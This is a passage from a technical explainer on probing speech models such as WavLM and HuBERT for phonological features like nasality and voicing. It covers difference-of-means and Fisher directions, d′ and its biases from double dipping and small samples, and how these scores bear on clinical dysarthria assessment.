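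If a speaker pronounces [b], [d] and [ɡ] without voicing but controls the velum normally, the average position of the stops falls from 0.22 to 0, and their distance from the nasals grows from 1.12 to 1.34. The voicing error therefore improves the nasality score. If the comparison set contains only [b], [d] and [ɡ], the direction has no voicing component and the same error doesn't affect the score. But this leaves fewer stops to measure, which matters for speakers with short recordings.

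Limiting the stops to voiced ones does not remove sonorance, because [m] and [b] differ in both nasality and sonorance. This is acceptable for a clinical test, because one movement, opening the velum, changes both. Testing whether the model represents nasality apart from sonorance requires another comparison, such as nasals with [l], [r], [j] and [w], which are also voiced and sonorant. But those sounds let air flow through the mouth and nasals do not, so that comparison introduces a different feature. If the directions from the two comparisons have a clearly positive cosine, nasality is the most likely reason, because it is the main difference they share.

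In an average over tokens, the shares also depend on how often each phone occurs, because a common phone such as [t] counts for more than a rare one. If 60% of the stop tokens are voiceless, the voicing share of the direction rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and place of articulation may no longer cancel out. Averaging each phone's tokens first, and then averaging across phones, preserves the shares given in the table.

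### Subtracting the averages

Write $\bar h_+$ for the average vector of the positive set and $\bar h_-$ for that of the negative set. The feature direction is

$$w=\frac{\bar h_+-\bar h_-}{\|\bar h_+-\bar h_-\|}.$$

If the vectors had only two coordinates, the averages might be (5, 3) for nasals and (3, 2) for stops. The difference is (2, 1), and dividing it by its length, 2.24, gives the direction (0.89, 0.45). A new phone with the vector (4, 2) is placed along this direction by multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of the direction and adding the products, which gives 4.47. The midpoint of the two averages is at 4.70, so the new phone is slightly nearer to the stops.

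Muller and colleagues scale the difference to length one, as in the formula. Scaling doesn't affect d′, because it changes the gap between the sets and their spread by the same factor. But it matters when moving activations along a direction, so Choi and colleagues keep the original length. Adding their unscaled vector to an activation moves it by the average distance between the two sets.

Muller and colleagues compute the directions separately for each language, using only healthy speakers, and require at least five tokens in each set. They call the method "training-free" because they don't train a model to rate severity, but it still depends on phone labels and on someone choosing the sets.

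### Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression

The difference of means ignores how much the phones in each set vary. Fisher's linear discriminant takes this into account:

$$w_{\text{Fisher}}\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h_+-\bar h_-).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. It records how much each coordinate varies among phones of the same set, and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the contrast. Of all directions, Fisher's has the largest gap between the averages relative to the spread within the sets,

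$$\frac{w\cdot(\bar h_+-\bar h_-)}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}}.$$

Take the mean difference (2, 1) again. Let the standard deviation within each set be 2 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, with no correlation between them. The first coordinate might, for instance, also vary with the speaker's voice. Along the mean difference, the separation is

$$\frac{2\cdot2+1\cdot1}{\sqrt{2^2\cdot2^2+1^2\cdot0.5^2}}=\frac{5}{4.03}=1.24.$$

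For Fisher's direction, divide each coordinate of the difference by its variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25), or (0.5, 4). The separation is now

$$\frac{0.5\cdot2+4\cdot1}{\sqrt{0.5^2\cdot2^2+4^2\cdot0.5^2}}=\frac{5}{2.24}=2.24.$$

| Direction | Weights | Separation in pooled standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 1) | 1.24 |
| Fisher | (0.5, 4) | 2.24 |
| First coordinate alone | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
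| Second coordinate alone | (0, 1) | 2.00 |

If both sets are normally distributed and equally large, a cut-off halfway between their averages misclassifies about 27% of phones along the mean difference and 13% along Fisher's direction. The mean difference misclassifies more phones than the second coordinate alone because it puts most of its weight on the noisy coordinate.

The two methods agree when the mean difference lies along a principal axis of the within-class variation, as it always does when the phones vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, Fisher's direction separates the sets better. Muller and colleagues write in a figure caption that they compute d′ "along the optimal discriminant direction", but their formula uses the plain difference of means, so their scores may be lower than the optimal direction would give for the same activations.

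Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, models the probability that a phone belongs to the positive set as

$$P(+\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the labels in the data are as probable as possible. If both sets are normally distributed with the same covariance, the exact log-odds of the two sets are a linear function of $h$ with weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h_+-\bar h_-)$. In that case, logistic regression approaches Fisher's direction as the data grow. Otherwise the two can differ, because logistic regression depends most on the phones near the boundary, whereas Fisher's method uses only the averages and the covariance.

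Both methods need much more data than a subtraction. For vectors of 768 numbers, $\Sigma$ has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate, and the estimate has no inverse if there are fewer tokens than coordinates. Logistic regression has a related problem, since a flat boundary in a 1,024-dimensional space can separate up to 1,025 points in general position, however they are labelled. A probe trained on 500 nasal and 500 oral tokens could therefore reach 100% accuracy on its training data even if the labels were random.

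The standard remedy is to regularise the estimate. Fisher's method does this by mixing $\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix, which represents equal variation in every direction, and logistic regression does it by penalising large weights. As the regularisation gets stronger, both directions turn towards the difference of means. The difference of means is in this sense the most strongly regularised of the linear probes, and a reasonable choice for small datasets.

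The difference of means is also the right vector for moving activations. In the example, adding (2, 1) to every stop moves the average stop to the average nasal. Along Fisher's direction, a shift of (0.15, 1.23) is enough to give the average stop the same Fisher probe score as the average nasal, but the shifted stops would not have activations typical of nasals.

### How many tokens, and how many phones

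Choi and colleagues measured how many tokens are needed to estimate a direction. Their references were eight directions computed from all their training data. They recomputed each one from 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 randomly chosen tokens per set, with 1,000 repetitions. The cosine similarity to the reference rose steadily with the number of tokens and approached 1 at 256 per set in both TIMIT and VoxAngeles.

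This is roughly what the arithmetic of averages predicts. The error in an average shrinks as tokens are added, and in a space with many dimensions it is nearly orthogonal to the true difference. The expected cosine for $N$ tokens per set is then about

$$\cos\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k/N}},$$

where $k$ compares the spread of the phones with the distance between the averages. Choi and colleagues found a cosine of around 0.5 with four tokens, which makes $k$ about 12. The formula then gives 0.28 for one token, 0.76 for 16, 0.92 for 64 and 0.98 for 256. At the minimum of five tokens that Muller and colleagues set, it would be only 0.54, although pooling many healthy speakers usually gives them far more.

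*Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* reports that its method, which relies on such directions, needs less than a minute of labelled speech. At TIMIT's average phone length, a minute contains at most about 720 phones, enough for a few hundred tokens on each side of a common contrast such as voicing, but not for a rare contrast.

Random sampling also ensures variety. The 256 tokens in the experiment came from many speakers and phones, which makes them a much better sample of nasality than 256 tokens of [m] from one speaker would be.

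A further test by Choi and colleagues shows this for phones. They computed each direction from all the tokens of a single pair, such as [b] and [p] for voicing. Phones in TIMIT have from a few hundred to over a thousand tokens each, but the cosine with the full-data direction stayed around 0.5, no better than with four tokens drawn from the whole set. The difference between [b] and [p] is already well measured, but it is not the same as the average difference between voiced and voiceless consonants, so more recordings of the same two phones would not help.

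Choi and colleagues attribute the low cosine to the fact that two phones often differ in several features at once. This is true of most pairs they tested, which included every combination of a phone with the feature and a phone without it. A voicing pair could be [b] and [s], which also differ in place and manner. The explanation is weaker for [b] and [p], which PanPhon distinguishes only by voicing. Part of the mismatch for that pair may come from the reference, since the PanPhon voicing direction also contains sonorance. A single pair can therefore have a low cosine because it isolates voicing better than the reference does.

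Averaging several matched pairs is a good compromise. If one pair's difference has a cosine of 0.5 with the reference, the part unrelated to the reference is about 1.7 times as long as the shared part. If these unrelated parts are independent across pairs, averaging five pairs raises the expected cosine to 0.79. For voicing, the five pairs could be [b]–[p], [d]–[t], [ɡ]–[k], [v]–[f] and [z]–[s], which would not add sonorance.

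### Directions that overlap

Choi and colleagues also compared the eight directions with one another in the final layer of WavLM. Vowel directions were nearly orthogonal to consonant directions, but within each group some overlapped considerably. The nasal, sonorant and voicing directions had positive cosines with one another, and the strident direction had a negative cosine with the sonorant one. The high and low directions had a strongly negative cosine. In VoxAngeles, the lip-rounding direction also had positive cosines with the high and back directions and a negative one with the low direction.

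Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions capture real relations between features, since nasals are always sonorant, and sonorants are almost always voiced. However, the choice of phones can produce much of the overlap even in a model that keeps the features apart. Suppose that nasality, sonorance and voicing had orthogonal vectors of equal length, and consider the phones that Muller and colleagues name in their lists. Ignoring all other features, the three directions would be

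$$\begin{aligned}
d_{\text{nasality}}&=v_{\text{nas}}+v_{\text{son}}+0.5\,v_{\text{voi}},\\
d_{\text{sonorance}}&=0.43\,v_{\text{nas}}+v_{\text{son}}+0.5\,v_{\text{voi}},\\
d_{\text{voicing}}&=v_{\text{voi}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The 0.43 arises because three of the seven sonorants are nasals. The nasality and sonorance directions have a cosine of 0.93, although the underlying vectors have a cosine of zero. Voicing has a cosine of 0.33 with nasality and 0.42 with sonorance.

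If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.9, a phone that moves one unit along the first also moves 0.9 units along the second. If the nasality and sonorance directions are this similar, a speaker whose nasals become less distinct from stops will tend to get lower scores for both. The two low scores are closer to one finding than to two, so a clinician should not conclude from them that two parts of the speech system are failing.

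The features high and low have a similar problem. Vowel height is largely a single scale, from [i] through [ɛ] to [æ], and the two features divide it at different points. The negative set for low has six vowels, four of which make up the entire positive set for high. The two scores mostly measure the same thing, though they can still differ because the middle vowels are grouped with the low vowels in the contrast for high and with the high vowels in the contrast for low.

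Rounding overlaps with backness in English. All three rounded vowels on the list are back, but only two of the seven unrounded vowels are, so the rounding direction contains about 0.7 of the backness vector. Including French front rounded vowels, such as the one in *lune*, would reduce the overlap.

A researcher who wants to separate overlapping features can estimate them together. In the regression

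$$h=\beta_0+\sum_f x_f\,\beta_f+\varepsilon,$$

The variable $x_f$ is 1 if the phone has feature $f$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. Each $\beta_f$ is the change associated with feature $f$ when the other features stay the same. The regression can separate features only if the phones combine them in different ways. English has voiced sounds that are not sonorant, such as [b], and sonorants that are not nasal, such as [l], so the regression can separate voicing, sonority and nasality. But English has no voiceless nasal phonemes, so the estimate for nasality relies on the assumption that nasality would have the same effect with and without voicing.

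A simpler method subtracts the nasality direction's component along the sonorance direction. The result depends on which direction is left unchanged, because removing nasality from sonorance instead gives a different pair of directions. Even if the directions are orthogonal, phones' scores on them can be correlated when the phones in a set tend to vary along both together.

### Single coordinates and dimension 414

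A feature direction is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the vector, 768 of them in a BASE model. In *Dimension 414 and Minimal Embedding Dimensions for Phonetic Feature Encoding in WavLM*, Sivalingam and Thayasivam (2025) looked instead for a single number that carries each contrast, for voicing, nasality and fricatives. They trained 39 probes on 4,018 phone vectors from TIMIT, with one probe per feature at each of 13 layers of WavLM Base. Each probe had one hidden layer.

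To rank the coordinates, they used integrated gradients, a method that divides a probe's output among its inputs. It moves gradually from a baseline vector $x'$ to the actual vector $x$ and adds up how much each coordinate changes the output $F$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Coordinate 414 ranked first in 38 of the 39 probes and second in the other. Its contribution was positive for voicing and negative for nasality and fricatives. Sivalingam and Thayasivam conclude that WavLM concentrates phonetic information in a few coordinates, and that 414 reflects how clear the resonances of the vocal tract are. In support, they found that the average value of 414 in an utterance correlated strongly with measurements of the two lowest resonances. They also found that probes could keep most of their performance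 with only the highest-ranked coordinates.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks because the baseline was a vector of zeros. For a linear probe, the formula reduces to the coordinate's value times its weight. A coordinate that is always near 20, with a weight of 0.1, contributes about 2 to every phone's score. If half the phones are nasal, a coordinate that is 1 for nasals and 0 for other sounds, with a weight of 1, contributes 0.5 on average. The first coordinate ranks higher even though it doesn't help distinguish nasal phones from oral ones. The probes in the study were not linear, but the same problem can occur with them, and it would explain why one coordinate came first for three different features in almost every layer.

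Using the average vector as the baseline would largely rule this out. Removing only coordinate 414 and measuring how much worse the probes perform would also largely rule it out, since keeping only the best coordinates shows that they are sufficient, but not that any one of them is necessary. Sivalingam and Thayasivam leave tests with other baselines and random seeds to future work.

The signs also make it hard to interpret coordinate 414 as just one of the three features. Nasals are voiced, so a coordinate for voicing should be high for them, yet 414 has a negative sign for nasality. The pattern would make sense if the coordinate separated vowels, which are voiced and have strong resonances, from consonants in general.

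A single coordinate can still be a better probe than the mean difference, as the second one was in the worked example. The mean difference makes it easy to check how much each coordinate matters, because the squared entries of a direction of length one add up to 1. An even spread over 768 coordinates would give each about 0.13%. If the squared entry for coordinate 414 made up a large part of the total in all three directions, that would support the claim that the contrast is concentrated there. Otherwise, the contrast would be spread over many coordinates, and no single one would be a good substitute for the direction.

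### Other feature systems

PanPhon is only one way to describe speech sounds. Its features go back to Chomsky and Halle's *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968), which assumed one universal set of features for all languages (*PWESuite*, 2023). But later evidence suggests that features emerge from the sound patterns of each language. Mortensen and colleagues based PanPhon on the older kind of system for practical reasons, since more recent theories arrange features in hierarchies, which are difficult to write as a row of plus and minus signs.

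Databases also differ in size. According to *Generating Feature Vectors from Phonetic Transcriptions in Cross-Linguistic Data Formats* (2024), PanPhon covers about 5,000 sounds, PHOIBLE 3,000 and DistFeat 500, while Phonotacticon extends PanPhon to around 20,000. These sizes make little difference for the few dozen common phones in most probing experiments, where the choice of database matters only if it changes which set a phone belongs to.

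Mortensen's notes count central vowels as back, which puts schwa, the first vowel of *about*, in the positive set, but Muller and colleagues leave it out of their backness partition. Schwa is the most common English vowel and is usually short and weak, so including it could add shortness and lack of stress to a direction meant to describe tongue position.

*Do speech models use phonological features?* (Breiss and Gauthier, 2025) compared several feature systems with the activations of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. It used canonical correlation, which finds weighted sums of features that match weighted sums of activations as closely as possible. The systems differed only slightly in fit, but they made different kinds of errors on new data.

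The small differences in fit are unsurprising, because canonical correlation does not change when one feature system is a linear recoding of another. A system with the features "high" and "low" would score exactly the same as one with "high" and "mid", because each can be calculated from the other. A difference of means can change under such a recoding, since the low vowels and the mid vowels have different averages and so give different directions. The choice of feature system used to build the partitions therefore matters, even if the systems fit the model about equally well overall.

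Phonologists justify features partly by how sounds behave in a language. In Mortensen's Catalan examples, voiced stops and fricatives lose their voicing at the end of a word, but nasals and vowels do not, which is a reason to group sounds by sonorance. A speech model's representations might reflect such groupings, or only the acoustic similarity of the sounds in a set. Choi and colleagues, who tested only PanPhon, say they cannot tell from their results which of the two matters. A better test would group sounds by behaviour where that conflicts with acoustic similarity, but the two mostly agree in the common contrasts, such as nasals against stops.

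## Measuring separation with d′

Projecting each phone vector onto a feature direction gives one number. The index d′ measures the gap between two sets of these projections relative to the spread within them.

### From radar signals to projections

The index comes from signal detection theory, which engineers applied to radar between 1938 and 1945, according to *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*. A radar operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise. Psychologists study similar decisions, such as whether a faint tone is present or a scan contains a hidden object. As *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains, the theory assumes that each trial produces evidence that can be placed on a single scale. There is more evidence on average when the target is present, but the distributions with and without the target overlap, so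 the person picks a cut-off and answers "yes" above it.

Nobody can observe this evidence directly, so psychologists work it out from the answers. The standard formula, which *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* gives, is

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Someone who answers "yes" on 84% of the trials with a target and 16% of those without one has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

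With a speech model, the researcher can see the evidence, because the projections play that role. So d′ follows directly from their means $\mu$ and variances $s^2$:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{s_p},\qquad s_p^2=\frac{(n_+-1)s_+^2+(n_--1)s_-^2}{n_++n_--2}.$$

Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's *d*. Suppose three nasals have projections of 5, 6 and 7, and five stops have projections of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The means are 6 and 3, and the variances are 1 and 2.5. The pooled variance is (2 × 1 + 4 × 2.5)/6 = 2, so d′ is (6 − 3)/√2 ≈ 2.12. Some researchers use the plain average of the two variances instead, which gives a d′ of 2.27 here. The two versions agree when the sets are the same size.

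Adding the same amount to every projection doesn't change d′. If a microphone shifts all of a speaker's sounds equally along the nasality direction, the score stays the same, although a cut-off taken from other recordings might now classify every stop as a nasal. The score can also be negative, because a direction taken from other speakers may place this speaker's nasals lower, on average, than their stops.

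### Converting d′ into accuracy

If both sets follow normal distributions with the same spread, d′ determines how well a cut-off can separate them. When the sets are equally common, the best cut-off is halfway between the means, d′/2 standard deviations from each. The share of tokens on the correct side is then $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

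Another common measure is the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms for every cut-off. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen nasal has a higher projection than a randomly chosen stop. In units of the within-class standard deviation, the difference between two such projections has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the area is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$.

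| d′ | Best accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 1.1 | 71% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 |
| 4.2 | 98% | 0.999 |

About one token in 56 from the healthy speaker, whose nasality d′ was 4.2, would therefore fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. For the speaker with severe dysarthria, whose d′ was 1.1, almost three in ten would. These error rates apply to sorting activations along one line. A listener who hears an unclear [m] can also use the rest of the word and sentence, and a classifier that also uses other directions may do better.

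The accuracy formula also assumes that the two sets are equally common. If a speaker produces twice as many stops as nasals, the best cut-off moves towards the nasals. At a d′ of 1.1, accuracy then rises from 71% to 74%, but calling every token a stop would already give 67%.

### Uneven spread, stray tokens and mixed sets

Equal spread is often a poor assumption. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* points out that in detection experiments, the evidence tends to vary more when the target is present. Phone sets can also differ in spread. Suppose stops have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while nasals have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With equally large sets, d′ is 2.06, which converts to 85% accuracy. But a cut-off at 2 classifies 91% of phones correctly, because nasals vary so little that the cut-off can be close to their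 mean. The area under the ROC curve calculated from d′ is still correct, since its formula uses only the average of the two variances.

Skewed distributions cause a different problem. When d′ is high, a few stray tokens can affect it more than how the speaker pronounces the rest. Suppose stops and nasals are six standard deviations apart, but the aligner misplaces one nasal in twenty so badly that its vector looks like a stop's. This lowers d′ from 6 to 4.2, while accuracy only falls from 99.9% to 97.4%.

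Most phone sets also contain several phones, and the average can hide large differences between them. A speaker's [m] and [n] might lie six standard deviations from the stops while their [ŋ] lies among the stops. If each nasal supplies a third of the tokens, d′ is 1.8. A speaker who pronounces all three nasals somewhat unclearly could get the same score. For the first speaker, converting d′ to accuracy gives 81%, close to the true 83%, but the two speakers have very different problems, which only separate scores or a plot for each phone would reveal.

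A researcher can calculate the area without assuming normality by counting the pairs in which the nasal is higher, counting a tie as half. The small example has three nasals and five stops, which make 15 pairs. The nasal is higher in 14 and ties in one, so the area is 14.5/15, or 0.97, whereas the formula gives 0.93. However, the area barely changes among clear speakers, because it can't exceed 1 and is already 0.98 at a d′ of 3. This makes d′ more useful for telling good separation from excellent separation.

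### Scoring the tokens that set the direction

All of this assumes that the tokens projected onto the feature direction were not used to estimate it. If they were, d′ can be high even when the representations do not encode the feature.

Suppose a researcher randomly splits recordings of [m] into two sets of $n$ tokens, so that there is no real contrast between them. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each phone vector have $D$ independent coordinates with a variance of 1. The average of $n$ tokens has a variance of $1/n$ in each coordinate, and the difference $\delta$ between two such averages has a variance of $2/n$. Adding up the squares over all the coordinates gives

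$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2=\frac{2D}{n}.$$

The feature direction is $\delta/\|\delta\|$. Along it, the gap between the averages of the same two sets is

$$\delta\cdot\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}=\|\delta\|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2D}{n}}.$$

The tokens still have a standard deviation of about 1 along this line, so d′ is about equal to the gap. For a BASE model, which represents each token with 768 numbers, d′ is about 7.8 with 25 tokens per set, much higher than the healthy speaker's 4.2. It falls to 3.9 with 100 tokens per set and is still 0.9 with 2,000.

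The two sets differ slightly by chance in every coordinate, and the subtraction produces a direction along which all these differences add to the separation. Over 768 coordinates, they add up to a large gap. New tokens of [m] won't have the same chance differences, so their expected d′ along this direction is zero.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they measure how well a group of neurons distinguishes two stimuli. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues derived a correction in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (2015). Part of it subtracts $2N/T$, the same term as $2D/n$, from the squared separation, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $T$ is the number of trials per stimulus.

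They also found that held-out data underestimate separation when data are scarce. The direction contains errors from the first set of trials, so it isn't the best one for the new trials. In a simulation with 50 neurons, a decoder tested on held-out trials needed 25 times as many trials as neurons to reach 90% of the true information, which is proportional to squared separation. A difference of means needs less data than this decoder but has the same weakness.

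For the simple case above, if the true separation is $\Delta$, the expected scores are roughly

$$d'_{\text{same tokens}}\approx\sqrt{\Delta^2+\frac{2D}{n}},\qquad d'_{\text{new tokens}}\approx\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+2D/n}}.$$

Multiplying the two scores gives $\Delta^2$, so one is too high by the same factor as the other is too low. Held-out scores are still safer, because they don't create a contrast where there is none.

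A method used in brain imaging also avoids both errors. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) explains that a squared distance between estimated averages is biased upward because squaring turns noise in either direction into extra distance. The method computes the difference between two conditions separately in independent parts of the data and multiplies the results. For speech, we would compute $\delta_1$ from one half of the tokens and $\delta_2$ from the other, then take $\delta_1\cdot\delta_2$. The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they cancel out on average and leave the true squared distance. With no real contrast, the result varies around zero.

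### Correlated activations and effective dimension

The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so they offer fewer than 768 independent chances for an accident. To account for this, let $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ be the variances of the tokens along the principal axes of their variation. The squared length of the chance difference is then about $2\sum\lambda_i/n$. Chance differences are largest along the axes where tokens vary most, so the variance of the tokens along the resulting direction is also above average, at about $\sum\lambda_i^2/\sum\lambda_i$. Dividing the first by the second gives

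$$d'^2\approx\frac{2D_{\text{eff}}}{n},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2}.$$

If all the variances are equal, $D_{\text{eff}}$ is $D$. If one axis has all the variation, it is 1.

Published measurements of a score called IsoScore give a rough value for the effective dimension. The score is a rescaled version of the same ratio, with $D_{\text{eff}}=1+(D-1)\times\text{IsoScore}$. *IsoScore* (2021) describes it as approximately the fraction of dimensions that the data use uniformly. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, computed it for 250,000 frames of English speech in six models, including HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. The values ranged from nearly 0 to 0.18 across models and layers. For a model with 768 numbers per frame, 0.18 gives an effective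 dimension of 139.

| Tokens per set | No contrast, D = 768 | No contrast, D = 139 | True d′ of 3, same tokens, D = 139 | True d′ of 3, new tokens, D = 139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Even with the smaller dimension, 25 tokens per set are enough to produce a d′ above 3 when there is no real separation. The inflation would be much smaller in layers with an IsoScore near zero. At an IsoScore of 0.02, for example, the effective dimension is 16 and the false d′ for 25 tokens per set is 1.1.

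These figures are only a guide, because Mohamed and colleagues measured the variation among all frames, including differences between phones, while the formula requires the variation within the two sets, which may involve more or fewer dimensions. Other definitions of effective dimension give much higher numbers. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) reports an effective rank between 441 and 608 for layer nine of HuBERT, depending on the training settings. Using effective rank here would overstate the inflation, because it gives more weight to axes with little variation, which contribute almost nothing to a chance difference between averages.

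If many tokens come from one speaker, $n$ in the formula should be lower than the token count, which makes the inflation worse. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, warns against treating repeated observations of the same subject as independent.

### Holding out whole speakers

At a minimum, no token should be scored on a direction it helped set. For most clinical uses, it is better to hold out whole speakers. Testing on new tokens from the same speaker avoids the effect of chance differences between individual tokens, but the direction still reflects how that person produces nasals and how their recording sounds.

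Muller and colleagues compute directions using only healthy speakers, so no patient's speech contributes to them. But according to a note in their first study, the healthy controls contribute both to the directions and to the healthy group's scores. This gives the controls an advantage over the patients when the two groups are compared.

With many controls, the advantage they get from chance differences is small. If they supply 2,000 tokens per set and the effective dimension is 139, it adds about 0.05 to a control's d′. The advantage could be serious for Swahili in the Muller and colleagues study of 3,374 speakers, where the healthy baseline is a single person. If this person supplied 30 tokens per set and had a true d′ of 3, they would score about 4.3 on their own direction, while a patient who spoke just as clearly would score 2.1 and seem to have lost half of the contrast. Muller and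 colleagues call the Swahili ratios unreliable.

A simple solution is to leave out one control at a time, compute the direction from the others and score the one left out. Then no control or patient would be scored with a direction computed from their own speech. A language with only one control would need recordings from more healthy speakers before this is possible.

Analysis choices also need separate data. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to measure and to test it. Picking the layer with the highest d′ and reporting that d′ is an example, and the reported value is probably too high because it is the best of 12 noisy scores. Researchers should fix the layer and phone sets in advance or choose them using speakers who are not in the final test.

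### Token counts in healthy speakers

Muller and colleagues found another pattern that looks like statistical bias. Healthy speakers with more phones in their recordings tended to have higher d′ scores, with rank correlations of +0.35 for stridency, +0.38 for voicing, +0.41 for nasality and +0.55 for sonorance. They conclude that d′ is "biased upward with more observations", because larger samples bring the means closer to their true values and reduce the pooled standard deviation relative to the gap between them.

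That explanation seems to be wrong. The standard deviation in d′ describes how much individual tokens vary, and recording more tokens doesn't make them vary less. More tokens do reduce the standard error, which is the uncertainty about the means, but the formula for d′ doesn't include it.

The known small-sample bias works in the opposite direction. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* explains that standardised mean differences such as Cohen's *d* are too high on average in small samples. When a sample happens to underestimate the spread, the ratio rises by more than it falls after an equal overestimate. For a direction fixed in advance and normally distributed projections,

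$$\mathbb{E}[\hat d']\approx\frac{d'}{J},\qquad J=1-\frac{3}{4m-1},\qquad m=n_++n_--2.$$

With a true d′ of 3, the average estimate is 3.32 for five tokens per set, 3.04 for 30 and 3.01 for 200. Multiplying the estimate by $J$ removes most of this bias and gives Hedges' *g*, which *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends. A short recording therefore gives a less certain d′, but a slightly higher one on average. Scoring tokens on their own direction also raises d′ more for small samples, so it can't explain the positive correlations either.

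Muller and colleagues also ran a test that points to a better explanation. They drew exactly 30 tokens per set from each speaker, computed d′, and repeated this 100 times. If token counts were responsible for the differences between collections, healthy speakers of the same language should now have similar scores. For English nasality, however, the averages were 4.76 in LibriSpeech, 3.40 in TORGO and 1.91 in UA-Speech. The gap between the highest and lowest was 85% of the mean, and for Spanish the corresponding figure was 76%. Muller and colleagues conclude from this that recording conditions and speech tasks matter most for the size of d′, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about bias. (The link between d′ and severity also survived the equal sampling.)

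On LibriSpeech, the average nasality score for healthy speakers rose from 4.57 to 4.76 after equal sampling removed most of the tokens, leaving 30 per set. The small-sample formula predicts a rise to about 4.63. The rest of the increase may come from a change in which speakers qualified.

In two Spanish collections, PC-GITA and Neurovoz, speakers have a median of 296 and 1,283 phones respectively, and d′ is about half as high in PC-GITA. Muller and colleagues attribute this difference in d′ to token count. But both collections use the same Spanish directions, and the small-sample bias at these sample sizes is only a percent or two. The twofold difference must come from something else that differs between the collections, such as the microphones, the rooms or what the speakers read. If longer recordings also tend to be cleaner, d′ would correlate positively with length across collections even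 if length had no effect on it.

A direct test would be to cut one long recording into shorter pieces and score each piece on the same direction. If the average score stays level or rises slightly as the pieces get shorter, length isn't the cause. The pieces should contain similar material, because the opening of a reading passage may have different words from the rest.

Besides its clean sound, LibriSpeech has the advantage that the HuBERT model in the study learned from 960 hours of its audiobook recordings. Its 150 speakers also provide most of the healthy English speech for the directions. The direction is therefore likely to suit LibriSpeech better than TORGO or UA-Speech, even if the speakers in all three pronounce nasals equally well.

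### A Dutch word list and the scale of d′

The type of speech can matter even more than the recording. In the larger study, Muller and colleagues found an average d′ for vowel lowness of 7.85 among healthy speakers in COPAS, a Dutch collection, compared with 3.05 among healthy speakers overall. They attribute the difference to a COPAS test of short words with one vowel between two consonants. The test measures intelligibility, so its words make the differences between phonemes as clear as possible. One part has 16 items that cover the Dutch vowels and diphthongs.

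This explanation is plausible because d′ depends on the spread as much as on the gap. If low and non-low vowels were equally far apart in both kinds of speech, cutting the spread to 39% would be enough to raise d′ from 3.05 to 7.85. Vowels in ordinary sentences vary with stress, speed and neighbouring sounds, and a list of carefully read words removes much of that variation. The list also changes which vowels are in the sets. Schwa, a non-low vowel common in connected Dutch speech, rarely occurs in stressed one-syllable words. Small-sample bias is far too weak to explain the difference, since it adds only about 11% to d′ even at the minimum of five tokens per set.

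Scoring the same speakers on ordinary sentences would test the explanation directly, but Muller and colleagues did not do this. They also list COPAS as read sentences in their first study, so it isn't clear how much of the speech came from the word lists.

Languages also differ in their phones. In the first study, the average nasality d′ of healthy speakers was 5.64 in Mandarin and 2.84 in Spanish, which would convert to accuracies of 99.8% and 92%. Mandarin has no voiced stop phonemes, so its nasality contrast also includes almost the whole difference in voicing, while Spanish has both voiced and voiceless stops. The lower Spanish score therefore doesn't show that Spanish speakers pronounce nasals less clearly.

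These differences are large enough to make fixed thresholds unreliable. From their pooled data, Muller and colleagues suggest approximate nasality boundaries of 3.4 between healthy speech and mild dysarthria, 2.2 between mild and moderate, and 1.7 between moderate and severe. By these boundaries, the healthy UA-Speech speakers, who average 1.91, would count as having moderate dysarthria.

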